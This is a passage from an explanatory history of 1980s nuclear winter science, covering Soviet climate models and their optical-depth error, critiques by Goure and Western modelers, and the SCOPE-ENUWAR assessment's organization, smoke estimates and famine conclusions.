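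The model's main advantage was its ocean, whose upper layer could cool and exchange heat with the air. The first American three-dimensional simulations held the sea surface at a fixed temperature, so the sea could keep warming the air without cooling itself. This does little harm in a run of a few weeks but is a serious defect if the smoke stays up for months. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, report that the Soviet pair made one run of 400 days, with sunlight fixed at its annual average, so the simulated war did not take place in any particular season.

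*Об одном вычислительном эксперименте, моделирующем климатические последствия ядерной войны* ("On a computational experiment modeling the climatic consequences of nuclear war"; Aleksandrov and Stenchikov 1984), published in a Soviet mathematics journal, describes the experiment. The run began with smoke spread evenly over everything north of 12°N. All the particles were the same size, and in the first version the smoke did not move with the air. Average temperatures over land fell by up to 15°C within seven to ten days, with much larger drops in the continental interiors, and took about a year to return to normal. The journal received the paper on September 21, 1983, three months before the TTAPS paper appeared in *Science*, but Aleksandrov had seen a draft of the TTAPS paper by April, so the Soviet pair were not working ahead of TTAPS.

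Aleksandrov and Stenchikov tested the weakest part of the TTAPS climate model. TTAPS had calculated the temperature beneath a single column of air, which left it open to the objection that winds from the sea would keep the land from freezing. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov included winds and a sea, and in their calculation the interiors of the continents still froze. Robock and colleagues say this was the first such test with a three-dimensional general circulation model.

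In the model, the sun-heated smoke reached down to the level of the high mountains and plateaus, so glaciers and snow there melted rapidly while the lowlands froze. Goure considered this the study's only startling prediction and its most controversial.

In 1984 the two men changed their model so that winds could carry the smoke. Normally, warm air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics of each hemisphere, in two loops called Hadley cells. In the new run, the northern loop disappeared and the southern one expanded, carrying smoke across the equator. According to Goure, Aleksandrov projected that by day 99 Central America would cool by about 60°C and Central Africa by about 50°C. A tropical lowland that normally averages 27°C would fall to −33°C with the first cooling and −23°C with the second. The Soviet group was early to study smoke transport in the tropics, which was a worthwhile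 question, but these temperatures are not credible. Much of the error came from the amount of sunlight that the smoke absorbed in the model.

### Extinction read as absorption

Scientists use "optical depth" for two quantities. Extinction optical depth measures all the light that a smoke layer removes from a direct beam by absorbing or scattering it. Absorption optical depth measures only the light that the particles absorb and turn into heat. The difference is important because much of the scattered light still reaches the ground.

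TTAPS estimated that smoke absorbs about half of the light it intercepts and that dust absorbs about 1 percent. Goure reports that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov entered the TTAPS figure for total extinction in their model as absorption, which treated both smoke and dust as absorbing all the light they intercepted. For the 10,000 MT war, they used an absorption optical depth of 7, whereas the corrected figure was 2.2.

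An example shows how such an error could arise. Suppose smoke contributed 4.35 of the total extinction of 7, and dust the other 2.65. On the TTAPS percentages, the absorption would be

$$0.5 \times 4.35 + 0.01 \times 2.65 \approx 2.2.$$

The split between smoke and dust is only an illustration, but it shows that a mixture with an extinction of 7 can easily have an absorption of 2.2.

With the sun directly overhead, and counting absorption only, the fraction of direct light that gets through is

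$$e^{-7} \approx 0.0009 \quad \text{(about 0.1 percent)}$$

for the original figure and

$$e^{-2.2} \approx 0.11 \quad \text{(about 11 percent)}$$

for the corrected one. The mistake thus cut the light by a factor of about 120.

It had much less effect on the greatest cold, because even the corrected smoke blocked most of the sunlight. Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988), in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, a review from the US Air Force's geophysics laboratory, credit the atmospheric scientist Richard Lindzen with making this point at a seminar that Aleksandrov gave at MIT. Lindzen said that an optical depth of 3 or of 30 would give the same temperature drop, because practically no sunlight would reach the ground in either case. Even at an optical depth of 2.2, only about 1.2 percent of the sunlight gets through when the sun is 30 degrees above the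 horizon, because the light crosses twice as much smoke as it would from directly overhead.

The mistake mattered more for how long the cold would last. If the atmosphere removes a constant proportion of the remaining smoke each day, the time it takes for the optical depth to fall to 1 is proportional to the natural logarithm of its starting value. That logarithm is 1.95 for a starting depth of 7 and 0.79 for 2.2, so the dark period lasts about two and a half times as long when the depth starts at 7. This also helps explain the temperatures in the tropics, since a great deal of smoke was still left to travel south.

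### 150, 225 or 1,000 teragrams?

The sources seem to differ widely on how much smoke this model contained. Robock and colleagues put it at 150 Tg. Goure cites MacCracken of Livermore, who calculated that the absorption error was equivalent to putting about 1,000 Tg of smoke into the air, compared with 225 Tg in TTAPS.

What the model needed was an optical depth, and a mass follows from it only after someone decides how much light a gram of smoke absorbs. If smoke of total mass $M$ covers an area $A$ evenly, and each gram absorbs as much light as an opaque sheet of area $k$, then

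$$\tau = \frac{kM}{A}.$$

According to Muench and colleagues, TTAPS used a $k$ of 2 square meters per gram, because real smoke contains oils and other products of burning. For very pure soot the value is about 10. The area north of 12°N is about 200 million square kilometers. These numbers give the following masses:

| Absorption optical depth | Absorption per gram | Mass needed north of 12°N | Published figure it resembles |
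|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2 m² | about 220 Tg | 225 Tg, TTAPS |
| 7 | 2 m² | about 710 Tg | about 1,000 Tg, MacCracken |
| 7 | 10 m² | about 140 Tg | 150 Tg, Robock and colleagues |

The match in the middle row is rough, but it improves to about 890 Tg if the smoke covers the whole Northern Hemisphere, and MacCracken was giving a round number. The 150 Tg figure probably refers to nearly pure soot, which is also how Robock and colleagues describe the 150 Tg in their later simulations. A ton of smoke contains much less than a ton of soot. Tarko gives a baseline of about 200 Tg of smoke and other particles, of which 30 percent is elemental carbon. The conversion is an inference from the published numbers, but it removes most of the apparent conflict. The absorption optical depth of the Soviet pair's smoke was about three times what it should have been, although a reader who saw only the 150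 Tg figure would think they had used less smoke than TTAPS.

### The 100-megaton run

The first Soviet simulation covered only the 10,000 MT war. After the Washington conference, Aleksandrov's group also ran the TTAPS case of 100 MT exploded over cities. They assumed an optical depth of 3, as TTAPS had.

The average cooling over northern land again peaked at 15°C, the same as in a war with 100 times the yield, and temperatures returned to normal in about 90 days, as one would expect from Lindzen's argument. Moiseyev nevertheless wrote that a few months of such cold would end life on Earth, but no climate model could show that.

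The Soviet modelers found that smoke with an optical depth of 3 would bring severe cold. They assumed that 100 MT would produce that much smoke and did not calculate whether it would. This was the doubtful step, given the high smoke yield that TTAPS had assumed for this case. The run therefore does not show that the effect hardly depends on the number of weapons, though Tarko still presents it as that discovery.

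The run may also have repeated the absorption error. If the optical depth of 3 included both absorption and scattering, and half of it was scattering, the absorption should have been about 1.5, which lets through 22 percent of an overhead beam. Goure confirms that the Soviet simulations of 1984 still left out scattering.

### The correction of 1985

Stenchikov worked with Peter Carl of the East German Academy of Sciences to correct the figure, lowering the initial absorption optical depth from 7 to 2.2. They also changed where the smoke began and how fast it cleared. In one case it formed a belt between 24°N and 72°N, in another it lay only over the continents, and in a third it started in the lower layer of the atmosphere and rain removed it over 4 to 15 days, depending on the rainfall.

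Goure gives these results for the old and new runs:

| Run | Initial absorption optical depth | Peak average cooling over northern land, first 20 days | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 MT | 7 | 15°C | about 1 year |
| 100 MT on cities | 3 | 15°C | about 90 days |
| Revised, some smoke starting high | 2.2 | 10°C | about 70 days |
| Revised, smoke starting low | 2.2 | 8 to 9°C | about 50 days |

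The corrected optical depth does not explain the whole difference. Goure thought the most significant changes were that less smoke started in the upper troposphere and that rain removed it faster. The 100 MT run, which kept the old treatment of the smoke but started from an optical depth of 3, helps separate these effects a little. Its recovery time was already down to 90 days, so most of the drop from a year probably came from lower absorption, and the more realistic removal cut several more weeks.

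The revised model still predicted much of the danger. It gave maximum temperature drops of 20 to 40°C over central North America, Eastern Europe, Scandinavia and Siberia in the first 40 days, though the coarse grid makes any regional figure doubtful. Smoke took one to two months to spread through the Southern Hemisphere, longer than in the earlier run. Stenchikov concluded that even with heavy washout and less smoke at high altitude, the cooling would be enough to cause dire ecological damage.

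This was a better test of TTAPS than the 1983 run, because the smoke no longer absorbed everything. It also received far less attention. In *The Night After*, which Velikhov edited, Stenchikov gave 19 of his chapter's 29 pages to the older calculations and put the revision in the last third. Moiseyev and Velikhov kept quoting the earlier, colder figures.

### Dust storms on Mars

A second Soviet group worked from observations of Mars. Georgiy Golitsyn, a specialist in Martian dust storms, and Aleksandr Ginzburg, both of the Institute of Atmospheric Physics, treated these storms as a natural version of nuclear winter. When dust fills the Martian air, it absorbs sunlight that would otherwise heat the ground, so the air warms and the surface cools. They modeled this about as simply as possible, with a single temperature for the atmosphere and another for the surface.

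The comparison suggested that smoky air on Earth would be very stable. In a later paper, Golitsyn and Aleksandr Obukhov, the institute's director, predicted long droughts on the continents, with much of the remaining rain falling over the sea. In *The "nuclear winter" theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn*, a retrospective on his colleague's work, Ginzburg writes that the search for natural analogues of the catastrophe was a theme of many scientific meetings.

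The observations of Mars made this work valuable in a way the larger Soviet model wasn't, because they didn't come from a computer. Mars is a limited guide to Earth, though. It has no oceans to warm the land and no rain to clear the air, and its dust is much paler than soot. Martian storms show that airborne particles can warm the air and cool the ground, but they can't be used to estimate how much smoke a burning city would make or how long the smoke would stay up.

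The Soviet group was also less separate from the Americans than it looked. Golitsyn and Ginzburg took their figure of a million square kilometers of burning forest from Crutzen and Birks. Like the Soviet group, Sagan's group had come to nuclear winter partly through Martian dust storms, and Sagan drew the same analogy. Golitsyn and Ginzburg reported good agreement with an American calculation of the dust from an asteroid impact, but four of that paper's five authors also wrote TTAPS, so agreement with both studies was not much stronger evidence than agreement with one.

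There was at least one more Soviet model. Kirill Kondratyev, who had analyzed the effects of the nuclear tests on temperature, built a one-dimensional model of the same general type as the one in TTAPS. *Climatic implications of nuclear war according to an one-dimensional model* (Kondrat'ev, Moskalenko and Gusev, 1985) was submitted in February 1984, two months after TTAPS appeared. Public claims about independent confirmation never included it and concentrated on the other two groups.

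### Where the agreement came from

No Soviet group devised its own war scenario. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov used 10,000 MT because an early TTAPS draft had done so, and Golitsyn and Ginzburg relied on Crutzen and Birks. Tarko says that Soviet and American scientists obtained their forecasts "simultaneously and independently". But in the same article he says that a group of climate scientists, including Aleksandrov, met in early 1983 and agreed on a joint scenario that specified how much material the fires would put into the air, how high it would go and how large the particles would be. He presumably means the Cambridge review of TTAPS in April. If he remembers it correctly, the two sides had agreed on the most uncertain inputs before the Soviet calculation began.

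The Soviet figures for smoke and dust depended just as much on Western work. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov wrote that they had chosen the atmospheric pollution according to the estimates in Ambio, and five of the six works they cited were Western. When Goure asked Velikhov at Erice why Soviet scientists did not provide their own data, Velikhov answered, fairly accurately, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way."

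This dependence did the most to undermine the claim of confirmation, because the quantity of smoke was the weakest part of the theory. If a war had produced a fifth of the 225 Tg of smoke that TTAPS assumed, the absorption optical depth north of 12°N would have been about 0.44 instead of 2.2, and 64 percent of an overhead beam of sunlight would have reached the ground. TTAPS and the Soviet modelers would both have been wrong, and their agreement would not have revealed the error.

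The Soviet and American calculations also both left out the first few days, when smoke would rise in thousands of separate plumes and rain clouds would form over many of the fires. Muench and colleagues explain that all the early modelers began with the smoke already spread across whole regions, so none of them could tell how much smoke would wash out before spreading that far.

The Soviet researchers borrowed their model code, but not from TTAPS. Their model represented a two-level global atmosphere with winds and an ocean, while TTAPS used a detailed single column. The Soviet run could therefore have contradicted the TTAPS temperatures, and it did show milder cooling near coasts. The code differed less from that used in other work. MacCracken presented calculations at Erice in the same month as Aleksandrov, and Robock and colleagues say he used a similar model and obtained similar results.

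The Soviet and American models used the same well-established physics for sunlight and heat. The Soviet group's contribution was to add the movement of air and heat between land and sea. Even here, the match with TTAPS was weaker evidence than it appeared. Soviet scientists emphasized how closely the results agreed over the first 20 days, but the absorption optical depth in their model was about three times too high. Agreement that was not disturbed by such a large error could not have been a sensitive test.

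Muench and colleagues compared TTAPS with the calculations by Aleksandrov and MacCracken, and asked whether the similar results came from careful independent work or from groups in close contact using the same assumptions and data. They thought the truth was closer to the second. Their argument applies to the Americans too, because all three studies had optical depths above 3 for up to two weeks and were therefore bound to find similar peak cooling in the middle of continents. The studies differed more on how quickly the smoke would clear. Temperatures recovered halfway in one to four months in TTAPS, and in three to five months in Aleksandrov's calculations.

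### Goure and the modelers

Goure went further in his 1985 report, concluding that Soviet scientists had made no independent or new contribution. The Defense Nuclear Agency paid for both of his reports. It was part of the Defense Department, which had good reason to prefer a skeptical answer because nuclear winter had become an argument for deep cuts in its weapons.

Goure's scientific charges are well supported anyway. The evidence that the model and scenario were borrowed comes from Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's own paper. MacCracken, who was friendly with Aleksandrov, estimated the effect of the absorption error, and Stenchikov confirmed the error by correcting it. Goure also said explicitly that he was not judging whether nuclear winter itself was true. His sponsor is a better reason to distrust what he said about the scientists' motives. For example, he suggested that Stenchikov and Carl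 may have made their correction mainly to protect the Computing Center's reputation abroad. He gave no direct evidence for this, and scientists who cared about being right would have made the same correction.

By 1986 Goure had softened his verdict and credited the Soviet group with some original work: a crude three-dimensional model, an early attempt to simulate the movement of smoke, and a simulated sea whose temperature could change. He still denied that any of this independently confirmed the American results, and on the evidence above he was right.

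Western modelers criticized the work just as harshly at the time. Turco called it "a very weak piece of work, crude and seriously flawed". Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues in an article for confirming the result, but in a footnote to the same article he described the model as "still very crude". He is unlikely to have given much weight to a confirmation from a model he rated so low.

Later judgments are more favorable. Robock and colleagues, who include Brian Toon of TTAPS, count the Soviet paper among the founding studies and say that later American models validated its results, though their short history omits the absorption error. Their assessment conflicts less with Turco's than it seems to. Turco was asking whether anyone should rely on the Soviet numbers, while Robock's group was recording who had first tried the right kind of model, which can deserve credit even if the attempt was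 crude and its temperatures were wrong.

Stenchikov later became a professor at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The university's announcement of an award for his part in this history, *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022), says the Soviet scientists studied nuclear winter independently. It also credits him with "extending the American models" to three dimensions and the effects of the oceans. "Extending" is the more accurate description, though the wording is the university's and may not be his own.

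In September 1986, Goure wrote that the Soviet modeling effort might have run its course, but it had not. Ten weeks later, the journal of the Soviet Academy received *Numerical modeling of nuclear winter* (Ganopol'skii and Stenchikov, 1987), a paper on how the upper ocean would cool and the climate recover. It continued the most independent part of their work. Soviet journals could be slow, which made it hard to judge from outside whether research had stopped. Stenchikov submitted his paper on moving smoke, *Numerical modeling of the nuclear winter taking into account of aerosol spreading* (Stenchikov, 1986), in September 1984, but it did not appear until 1986.

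## How was the SCOPE-ENUWAR assessment made, and what did it conclude?

About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries took part in SCOPE-ENUWAR between 1982 and 1985. They assumed less smoke than TTAPS had but predicted similar cooling, and concluded that famine could kill more people than the explosions. One Soviet scientist sat on the committee that ran the project, and others contributed to both volumes of the report, but Western scientists wrote most of it.

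### A year's wait for Moscow

SCOPE's General Assembly met in Ottawa in June 1982, two months after Ambio published the article in which Crutzen and Birks raised the smoke problem. According to SCOPE's *Foreword* to the finished report, the delegates concluded that the risk of nuclear war "overshadows all other hazards to humanity and its habitat" and asked their executive committee what SCOPE could do. In September SCOPE's parent body, the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), called for a report that would give an "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable statement" of what nuclear war, even a limited one, would do to people and the rest of the biosphere.

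The first planning workshop did not take place until April 1983. Gilbert White of the University of Colorado, who had been SCOPE's president for six years, explained the delay in *Gilbert F. White*, an interview published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. The organizers would not go ahead without both American and Soviet participation, and setting up the project took them a year. "The Soviets finally came in on it," he said. He gave the interview in 1985, shortly before the report came out, so he probably remembered the events well. He did not say why the Soviet side hesitated or who in Moscow eventually agreed.

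There were probably two reasons for the condition. Soviet officials could have dismissed a purely Western report as propaganda, and a report without Americans would have lacked most of the leading researchers. But waiting meant that SCOPE started late. By the time the planners met in London, TTAPS was already in draft, and other scientists were reviewing it in Massachusetts that same month. SCOPE might have led the research if it had started at once. Instead, it spent much of its effort assessing results that people were already arguing about in public.

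SCOPE was part of ICSU, a non-governmental organization, which made it easier for both sides to join. It needed no treaty to begin work, and American scientists could take part without speaking for the Reagan administration. "Non-governmental" meant less on the Soviet side, because the Academy of Sciences was a state institution. ICSU's members included 66 national academies of science or equivalent bodies, and 36 countries belonged to SCOPE. White explained that SCOPE took on a problem only if it mattered internationally, cut across disciplines and would attract first-rate scientists.

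### Committee, money and workshops

A steering committee of nine ran the study and oversaw the choice of participants. Sir Frederick Warner, a British chemical engineer at the University of Essex, chaired it, and the university housed the coordinating office. White and Thomas Malone, who represented ICSU, were the two Americans. France, Sweden, West Germany, India, Japan and the Soviet Union had one member each. The Soviet member was G. K. Skryabin of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. Another Soviet scientist, the microbiologist G. A. Zavarzin, was vice-president of SCOPE itself.

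SCOPE and ICSU paid for the planning. The Royal Society of London financed the Essex office and hosted the first and last workshops, and other academies and institutes, including the Soviet Academy, hosted most of the rest. SCOPE lists major grants for travel and other expenses from five private American foundations, including the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. No defense ministry appears among the funders. The authors and reviewers volunteered their time, although several worked for government laboratories.

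Most of the workshops appear with their dates in SCOPE's *Acknowledgements* to the second volume:

| Date | Place | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 1983 | London | Planning |
| November 1983 | Stockholm | Planning and choice of issues |
| February 1984 | New Delhi | Planning and choice of issues |
| May 1984 | Leningrad | Planning and choice of issues |
| October 1984 | Paris | Radiation |
| January 1985 | Essex | Farming in the northern temperate zone |
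| February 1985 | Hiroshima and Tokyo | Effects on people |
| March 1985 | Toronto | Northern temperate ecosystems |
| March 1985 | Melbourne | Farming and ecosystems in the Southern Hemisphere |
| April 1985 | Caracas | Farming and ecosystems in the tropics |
| June 1985 | Essex | Research needs and review of the draft |

There was another workshop in Delft. The table lists only the subjects that concerned the biologists, but the meetings also covered others. In Paris, for example, Moiseyev talked about fire experiments.

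White said that the organizers held the workshops in different countries to reach scientists in each one and to get a global view of the problem. Each workshop split into working groups, whose leaders or rapporteurs wrote up what their group had agreed. The biologists held all their technical workshops and reviewed a complete draft in only nine months. Mark Harwell of Cornell University and Thomas Hutchinson of the University of Toronto, who led the biological half of the work, acknowledged that the haste might have caused omissions and uneven treatment.

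### Who wrote the report

The report has two volumes, one on the atmosphere and one on living things. The title pages and acknowledgments show where Soviet scientists took part:

| Role | People | Soviet members |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | 9 | Skryabin |
| Main authors, Volume I | 6 | None |
| Collaborators on the title page, Volume I | 7 | Aleksandrov, Golitsyn |
| Main authors, Volume II | 5 | None |
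| Additional contributors, Volume II | 39 | Lukyanov, Ponomarev, Svirezhev |
| Final review workshop, Volume II | 15 | Kuzin, Lukyanov, Svirezhev |

*Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* has one volume on the atmosphere (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) and one on living things (Harwell, Hutchinson and three others, 1985). Four of the atmospheric volume's six authors worked in the United States, one in Australia and one in West Germany.

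Yuri Svirezhev seems to have done the most on the Soviet side of the biological work. He coordinated what SCOPE calls an extensive effort by the Academy's Laboratory of Mathematical Ecology to evaluate the global consequences. He and Nick Lukyanov were leaders or rapporteurs of working groups at Leningrad, and they and Alexander Kuzin went to Essex in June 1985 for the final review. Two Western scientists, Phil Grime and Larry Bliss, then checked the completed draft one last time. Aleksandrov had been missing for more than two months when the reviewers met in Essex. Volume II lists him only among people who gave advice but could not attend the technical workshops.

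The project's sponsorship, supervision and discussion can therefore fairly be called joint, but the word is generous for the drafting because no Soviet scientist was a main author. The lists do not show how many pages or calculations the Soviet contributors supplied.

Soviet participation still mattered, because Skryabin signed the foreword with White and Malone, and it describes the danger and its uncertainties in some detail. American and Soviet representatives had accepted the same account of what a war between their countries might do, which made ENUWAR a shared risk assessment even though one side had done most of the writing.

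Half of Volume I's main authors were judging a theory they had helped to create. Turco and Ackerman had written TTAPS with three others, and Crutzen, who also sat on the steering committee, had started the subject with Birks. MacCracken and Charles Shapiro provided some balance, since both worked at Livermore, where scientists doubted some of the earlier assumptions about targets and fuel. This disagreement was probably a harder test of the draft than the one between East and West, because the Soviet modelers had taken most of their smoke figures from Western papers.

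### Smoke, cold and failing rains

Turco (1986) reprinted the whole executive summary of Volume I in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. The six authors examined a war of about 6,000 MT with more than 12,000 warheads, roughly half of what they counted in the NATO and Warsaw Pact arsenals. They thought the number of explosions over cities and industrial centers mattered more than any other feature of the war.

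They based their smoke estimate on the amount of material that could burn. As mentioned earlier, burning 25 to 30 percent of the wood and paper in cities would make from tens of teragrams (Tg) to more than 100 Tg of smoke. Cities and industrial areas also held a few billion tons of oil, plastics, asphalt and similar materials. Burning the same fraction of those would make 50 to 150 Tg of much blacker smoke, at least half of it elemental carbon. This much material could burn if fewer than a hundred of the largest industrialized cities burned completely. Forest fires might add tens of teragrams in summer and much less in winter, but only about a tenth of that smoke would be elemental carbon.

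The authors then assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50 percent of the smoke within the first day. They called this assumption a major uncertainty in every assessment to date. It left 50 to 150 Tg of smoke. These figures are roughly consistent. If "tens" of teragrams from wood and paper means about 30, the urban fires produce 80 to 250 Tg, and a loss of 40 percent leaves about 50 to 150.

This was less than in the TTAPS baseline war, and it lay almost entirely in the range where the climate was most sensitive to the amount of smoke.

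According to the summary, the remaining smoke would contain about 30 Tg of elemental carbon, which would cut sunlight at the ground by at least 90 percent if it spread over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. A rough check supports this. The area between 30°N and 70°N is about 110 million square kilometers. At 10 square meters per gram, the value for nearly pure soot, the absorption optical depth is

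$$\tau = \frac{10 \times 30 \times 10^{12}}{110 \times 10^{12}} \approx 2.7,$$

and about 7 percent of an overhead beam gets through. But the authors gave a range for the smoke and only one number for the carbon, which does most of the absorbing. With half as much carbon, about 26 percent of the beam would get through. With half as much again, less than 2 percent would. The single figure makes the darkness look more certain than it was.

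During the assessment, the SCOPE-ENUWAR scientists had to settle a dispute about how much fuel would burn. In 1985 Small and Bush estimated that nuclear explosions over rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less material than earlier studies had assumed. Pittock and his coauthors questioned some of their assumptions and raised the estimate about tenfold, which still left it up to ten times lower than the earlier figures. Turco thought the outcome made little difference to nuclear winter because cities and industry would produce most of the important smoke.

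The summary describes the cooling by region and season:

| Place and time | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Continents under dense smoke, war between spring and early fall | 20 to 40°C below normal within a few days | Not given separately |
| Northern middle latitudes, following weeks | Summer averages fall to those of autumn or early winter, with spells like midwinter in the interiors | Rain from rising warm air nearly stops, except perhaps at the smoke's southern edge |
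| Northern middle latitudes, war in winter | Perhaps no worse in many areas than a severe winter, but over a huge area at once | Initial changes much less pronounced |
| Northern subtropics, any season | Well below a normal cool season, near or below freezing away from the sea | The monsoon could fail almost completely |
| Southern middle latitudes | Probably no more than several degrees of cooling, since it would be winter there | Possibly somewhat less rain |
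| Worldwide, months to years later, if smoke stays high | Several degrees of cooling | Possibly much less rain, with weaker monsoons in Asia and Africa |

The season when the war began would therefore matter nearly as much as the amount of smoke. TTAPS could not show this because its model had no seasons. The summer figures also look less extreme than the term "nuclear winter" suggests. If a day that would normally average 22°C were 20°C colder, it would average 2°C, which is above freezing but disastrous for a growing crop.

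Volume I also assessed two older fears about nuclear war, ozone loss and fallout. It estimated that without smoke, nitrogen oxides would destroy 10 to 30 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere. In 1975, the National Academy of Sciences had projected that a larger war would destroy half. Smoke might make the loss substantially greater, but the authors could not yet say by how much. Fallout near the explosions could deliver doses lethal to unsheltered people across about 7 percent of the land in the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. Worldwide fallout would raise rates of cancer and mutation by a few percent at most.

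### From a few degrees to a lost harvest

Cold causes famine by damaging crops, so Harwell and Hutchinson's group worked out how cold, darkness and drought would affect crops, and how the loss of crops would affect people. Their methods, as listed in SCOPE's *Contents* for Volume II, included historical, statistical and physiological analyses, computer simulations of Canadian wheat and barley, a soybean model, and calculations of food supply for 15 countries.

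SCOPE's *Executive Summary* of the same volume identifies two ways cooling shortens a growing season. Crops take longer to ripen in cool weather, and frost ends later in spring and returns earlier in autumn. Crops might survive either effect alone, but the two together can leave them unripe when a killing frost arrives.

Agronomists measure ripening in degree-days, which add up how far each day's average temperature exceeds the minimum at which the plant grows. The time a crop needs is

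$$\text{days to ripen} = \frac{\text{degree-days required}}{\text{average temperature} - \text{minimum for growth}}.$$

Take a northern grain crop that needs 1,100 degree-days above 5°C, in a place where the growing season averages 16°C and lasts 115 days without frost. Suppose also that the temperature normally rises by a quarter of a degree a day in spring and falls as fast in autumn, so that each degree of cooling costs four frost-free days at either end. These are round numbers for illustration, not ENUWAR's own:

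| Cooling | Days needed to ripen | Days without frost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 115 |
| 1°C | 110 | 107 |
| 3°C | 138 | 91 |

One degree of cooling uses up the whole margin. With three degrees, the crop has accumulated only about two thirds of the warmth it needs when the frost comes, leaving little or no grain to harvest. This fits Sagan's warning about Canadian wheat. Farmers can switch to faster-maturing varieties when the climate cools slowly, but not if the war comes in June, when the crop is already planted.

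A harvest can also fail without any change in the season's average. A few cold nights during flowering, or too little rain or sunlight, may be enough. The biologists worried most about rice, which provided more than 80 percent of the food for nearly two billion people. The Los Angeles Times' *'Nuclear Winter' Seen Killing More Than Atomic Blasts*, a news story about the report's release, quotes their conclusion that severe climatic effects would essentially eliminate rice production in the Northern Hemisphere and perhaps in the Southern.

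The biologists next compared the lost harvests with the food in storage. Their analysis covered 15 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, big exporters such as Canada and Argentina, and countries with large populations such as India, China and Indonesia. They found that in much of the world, stored food would run out before farming could recover. They concluded that most of the world's population was at risk of starvation, and that this risk extended to countries far from the fighting, especially those that imported food or fuel and kept small reserves. Even if the war left nature untouched, wild plants and animals could not feed these people.

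SCOPE's *Introduction* to Volume II contains the assessment's best-known finding. Hundreds of millions of people would die in the explosions or soon after, and if the climate changed substantially, hunger would probably kill hundreds of millions more, or even billions.

Much of the physicists' dispute was about whether temperatures would first drop by 15°C or 35°C. The biologists considered this largely irrelevant to human survival, because crops are so sensitive to cold that even the smaller drop would devastate farming. They thought it mattered more how long a cooling of a few degrees would last.

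This was a good argument against waiting for perfect climate models, but it made the case depend on the part of the physics that scientists had studied least. Volume I reported that there had been much less analysis of what would happen after the first several weeks, and that the processes that would eventually remove the smoke were still uncertain. It could not determine whether the smoke was more likely to clear in a month or stay up for a year. If it cleared in a month, the northern temperate zone might lose little or none of the next summer's harvest after a war in November. If it stayed up for a year, one or more harvests would fail.

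The famine conclusion depended only partly on smoke. Modern farming needs fuel, fertilizer, spare parts and transport, and many countries relied on imported grain. The steering committee wrote that damage to farming and food distribution alone, with no change in the weather, would put a large part of the world's population in danger of severe shortages. This argument still applies if nuclear winter is rejected, as long as trade and industry collapse.

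### Ranges without odds

The steering committee divided the uncertainties into those about human actions, such as targets and the time of year, and those about physics and biology. Research could reduce only the second kind. The authors therefore tried to separate the two where they could, by asking what effects a given mass of smoke or episode of freezing would have, whatever war had caused it. This also had a diplomatic advantage, because American and Soviet scientists could agree on the effects of 100 Tg of smoke without agreeing on who would bomb which city.

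Volume I avoided both minimum and worst cases and looked for a "middle ground" that would include the likely consequences of a major war "with reasonable probability". It gave no figure for that probability, or for the chance that the true amount of smoke would lie between 50 and 150 Tg. Readers could therefore learn that severe cooling was plausible, but not how likely it was.

Volume II made almost no forecasts. It presented calculations of how vulnerable farms and food supplies were to changes of different sizes, and left readers to combine these with whichever climate projection they believed. The results remained useful when climate estimates changed, because a 3°C cooling has the same effect on wheat however likely it is. They were also easy to misread as forecasts. "A majority of the world is at risk of starvation" can sound like a prediction that a majority will starve, but the biologists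 explicitly denied predicting a worldwide loss of agriculture.

The general conclusions combine firm language with considerable caution. In the foreword, the committee found "substantial reason to believe" that a major war could disrupt the climate on a large scale, and no reason to assert confidently that it would not. It described the volumes as a general consensus, without unanimity on every point, and as a starting point for further work. Malone later wrote, in a letter to The Scientist about a May 1989 article, that the publication of the volumes in 1985 had resolved the scientific issue. The text that he and his colleagues put their names to in 1985 does not support this. In it, they called for continued research and periodic reappraisal, and said that some uncertainties would stay large for many years.

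The organizers agreed from the beginning not to deal explicitly with public policy, and they mostly kept to this. Sagan had used TTAPS to argue for deep cuts in both arsenals, but neither executive summary recommends a number of weapons, a treaty or a change of targets. The recommendations are for research, such as setting larger test fires and measuring how much soot rain removes.

The scientists left the choice of policy to others, but the volumes make it fairly clear that they thought the existing policy was badly informed. Harwell and Hutchinson's group complained that leaders were basing nuclear policy on an obsolete idea of what war would do. The steering committee wrote that playing down the environmental effects would be a "fundamental disservice to the future of global civilization". It also co-sponsored a conference on the ethical questions in Bellagio, Italy, in November 1984.

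### The release in September 1985

The team presented its findings in Washington in September 1985. The Los Angeles Times called the assessment the most detailed public study of nuclear winter so far. It reported Harwell as saying that the world after a nuclear war would look more like Ethiopia and Sudan, which were then suffering a famine, than like Hiroshima. He estimated that the indirect effects could kill 1 to 4 billion people. The newspaper put the world's population at about 4.6 billion, so if the war itself killed several hundred million people, practically everyone who survived it would die at his upper estimate.

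Harwell also said that more people would die in India, because of the loss of the monsoon, than in the United States and the Soviet Union combined. He insisted that the conclusions did not come from political activists or "environmental extremists".

The newspaper got the main point right and put famine in its headline, but it got some details wrong. It reported that smoke would rise 10 to 20 miles, whereas the executive summary gives a maximum of 10 to 15 kilometers, so somebody probably confused the units. It also wrote that the study assumed attacks on cities and fuel depots rather than on isolated missile silos, but the scenario included attacks on silos, and the authors had calculated the fallout downwind of them. The newspaper left out most of the caution about ranges and vulnerability but kept the prediction of billions of deaths.

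The article mentioned Warner, Harwell and scientists from 30 countries. It did not mention that any of them were Soviet, although the organizers had delayed the project for a year to make sure Soviet scientists would take part.

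## Did the findings survive better models?

Better climate models cut the predicted cooling by about half within five years of TTAPS, but the warning about famine barely changed. Soviet and Western scientists made some of the revisions together, at ENUWAR workshops that continued until 1988. They never settled how much soot a war would put high in the atmosphere, and scientists still disagree about it.

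### "Nuclear autumn"

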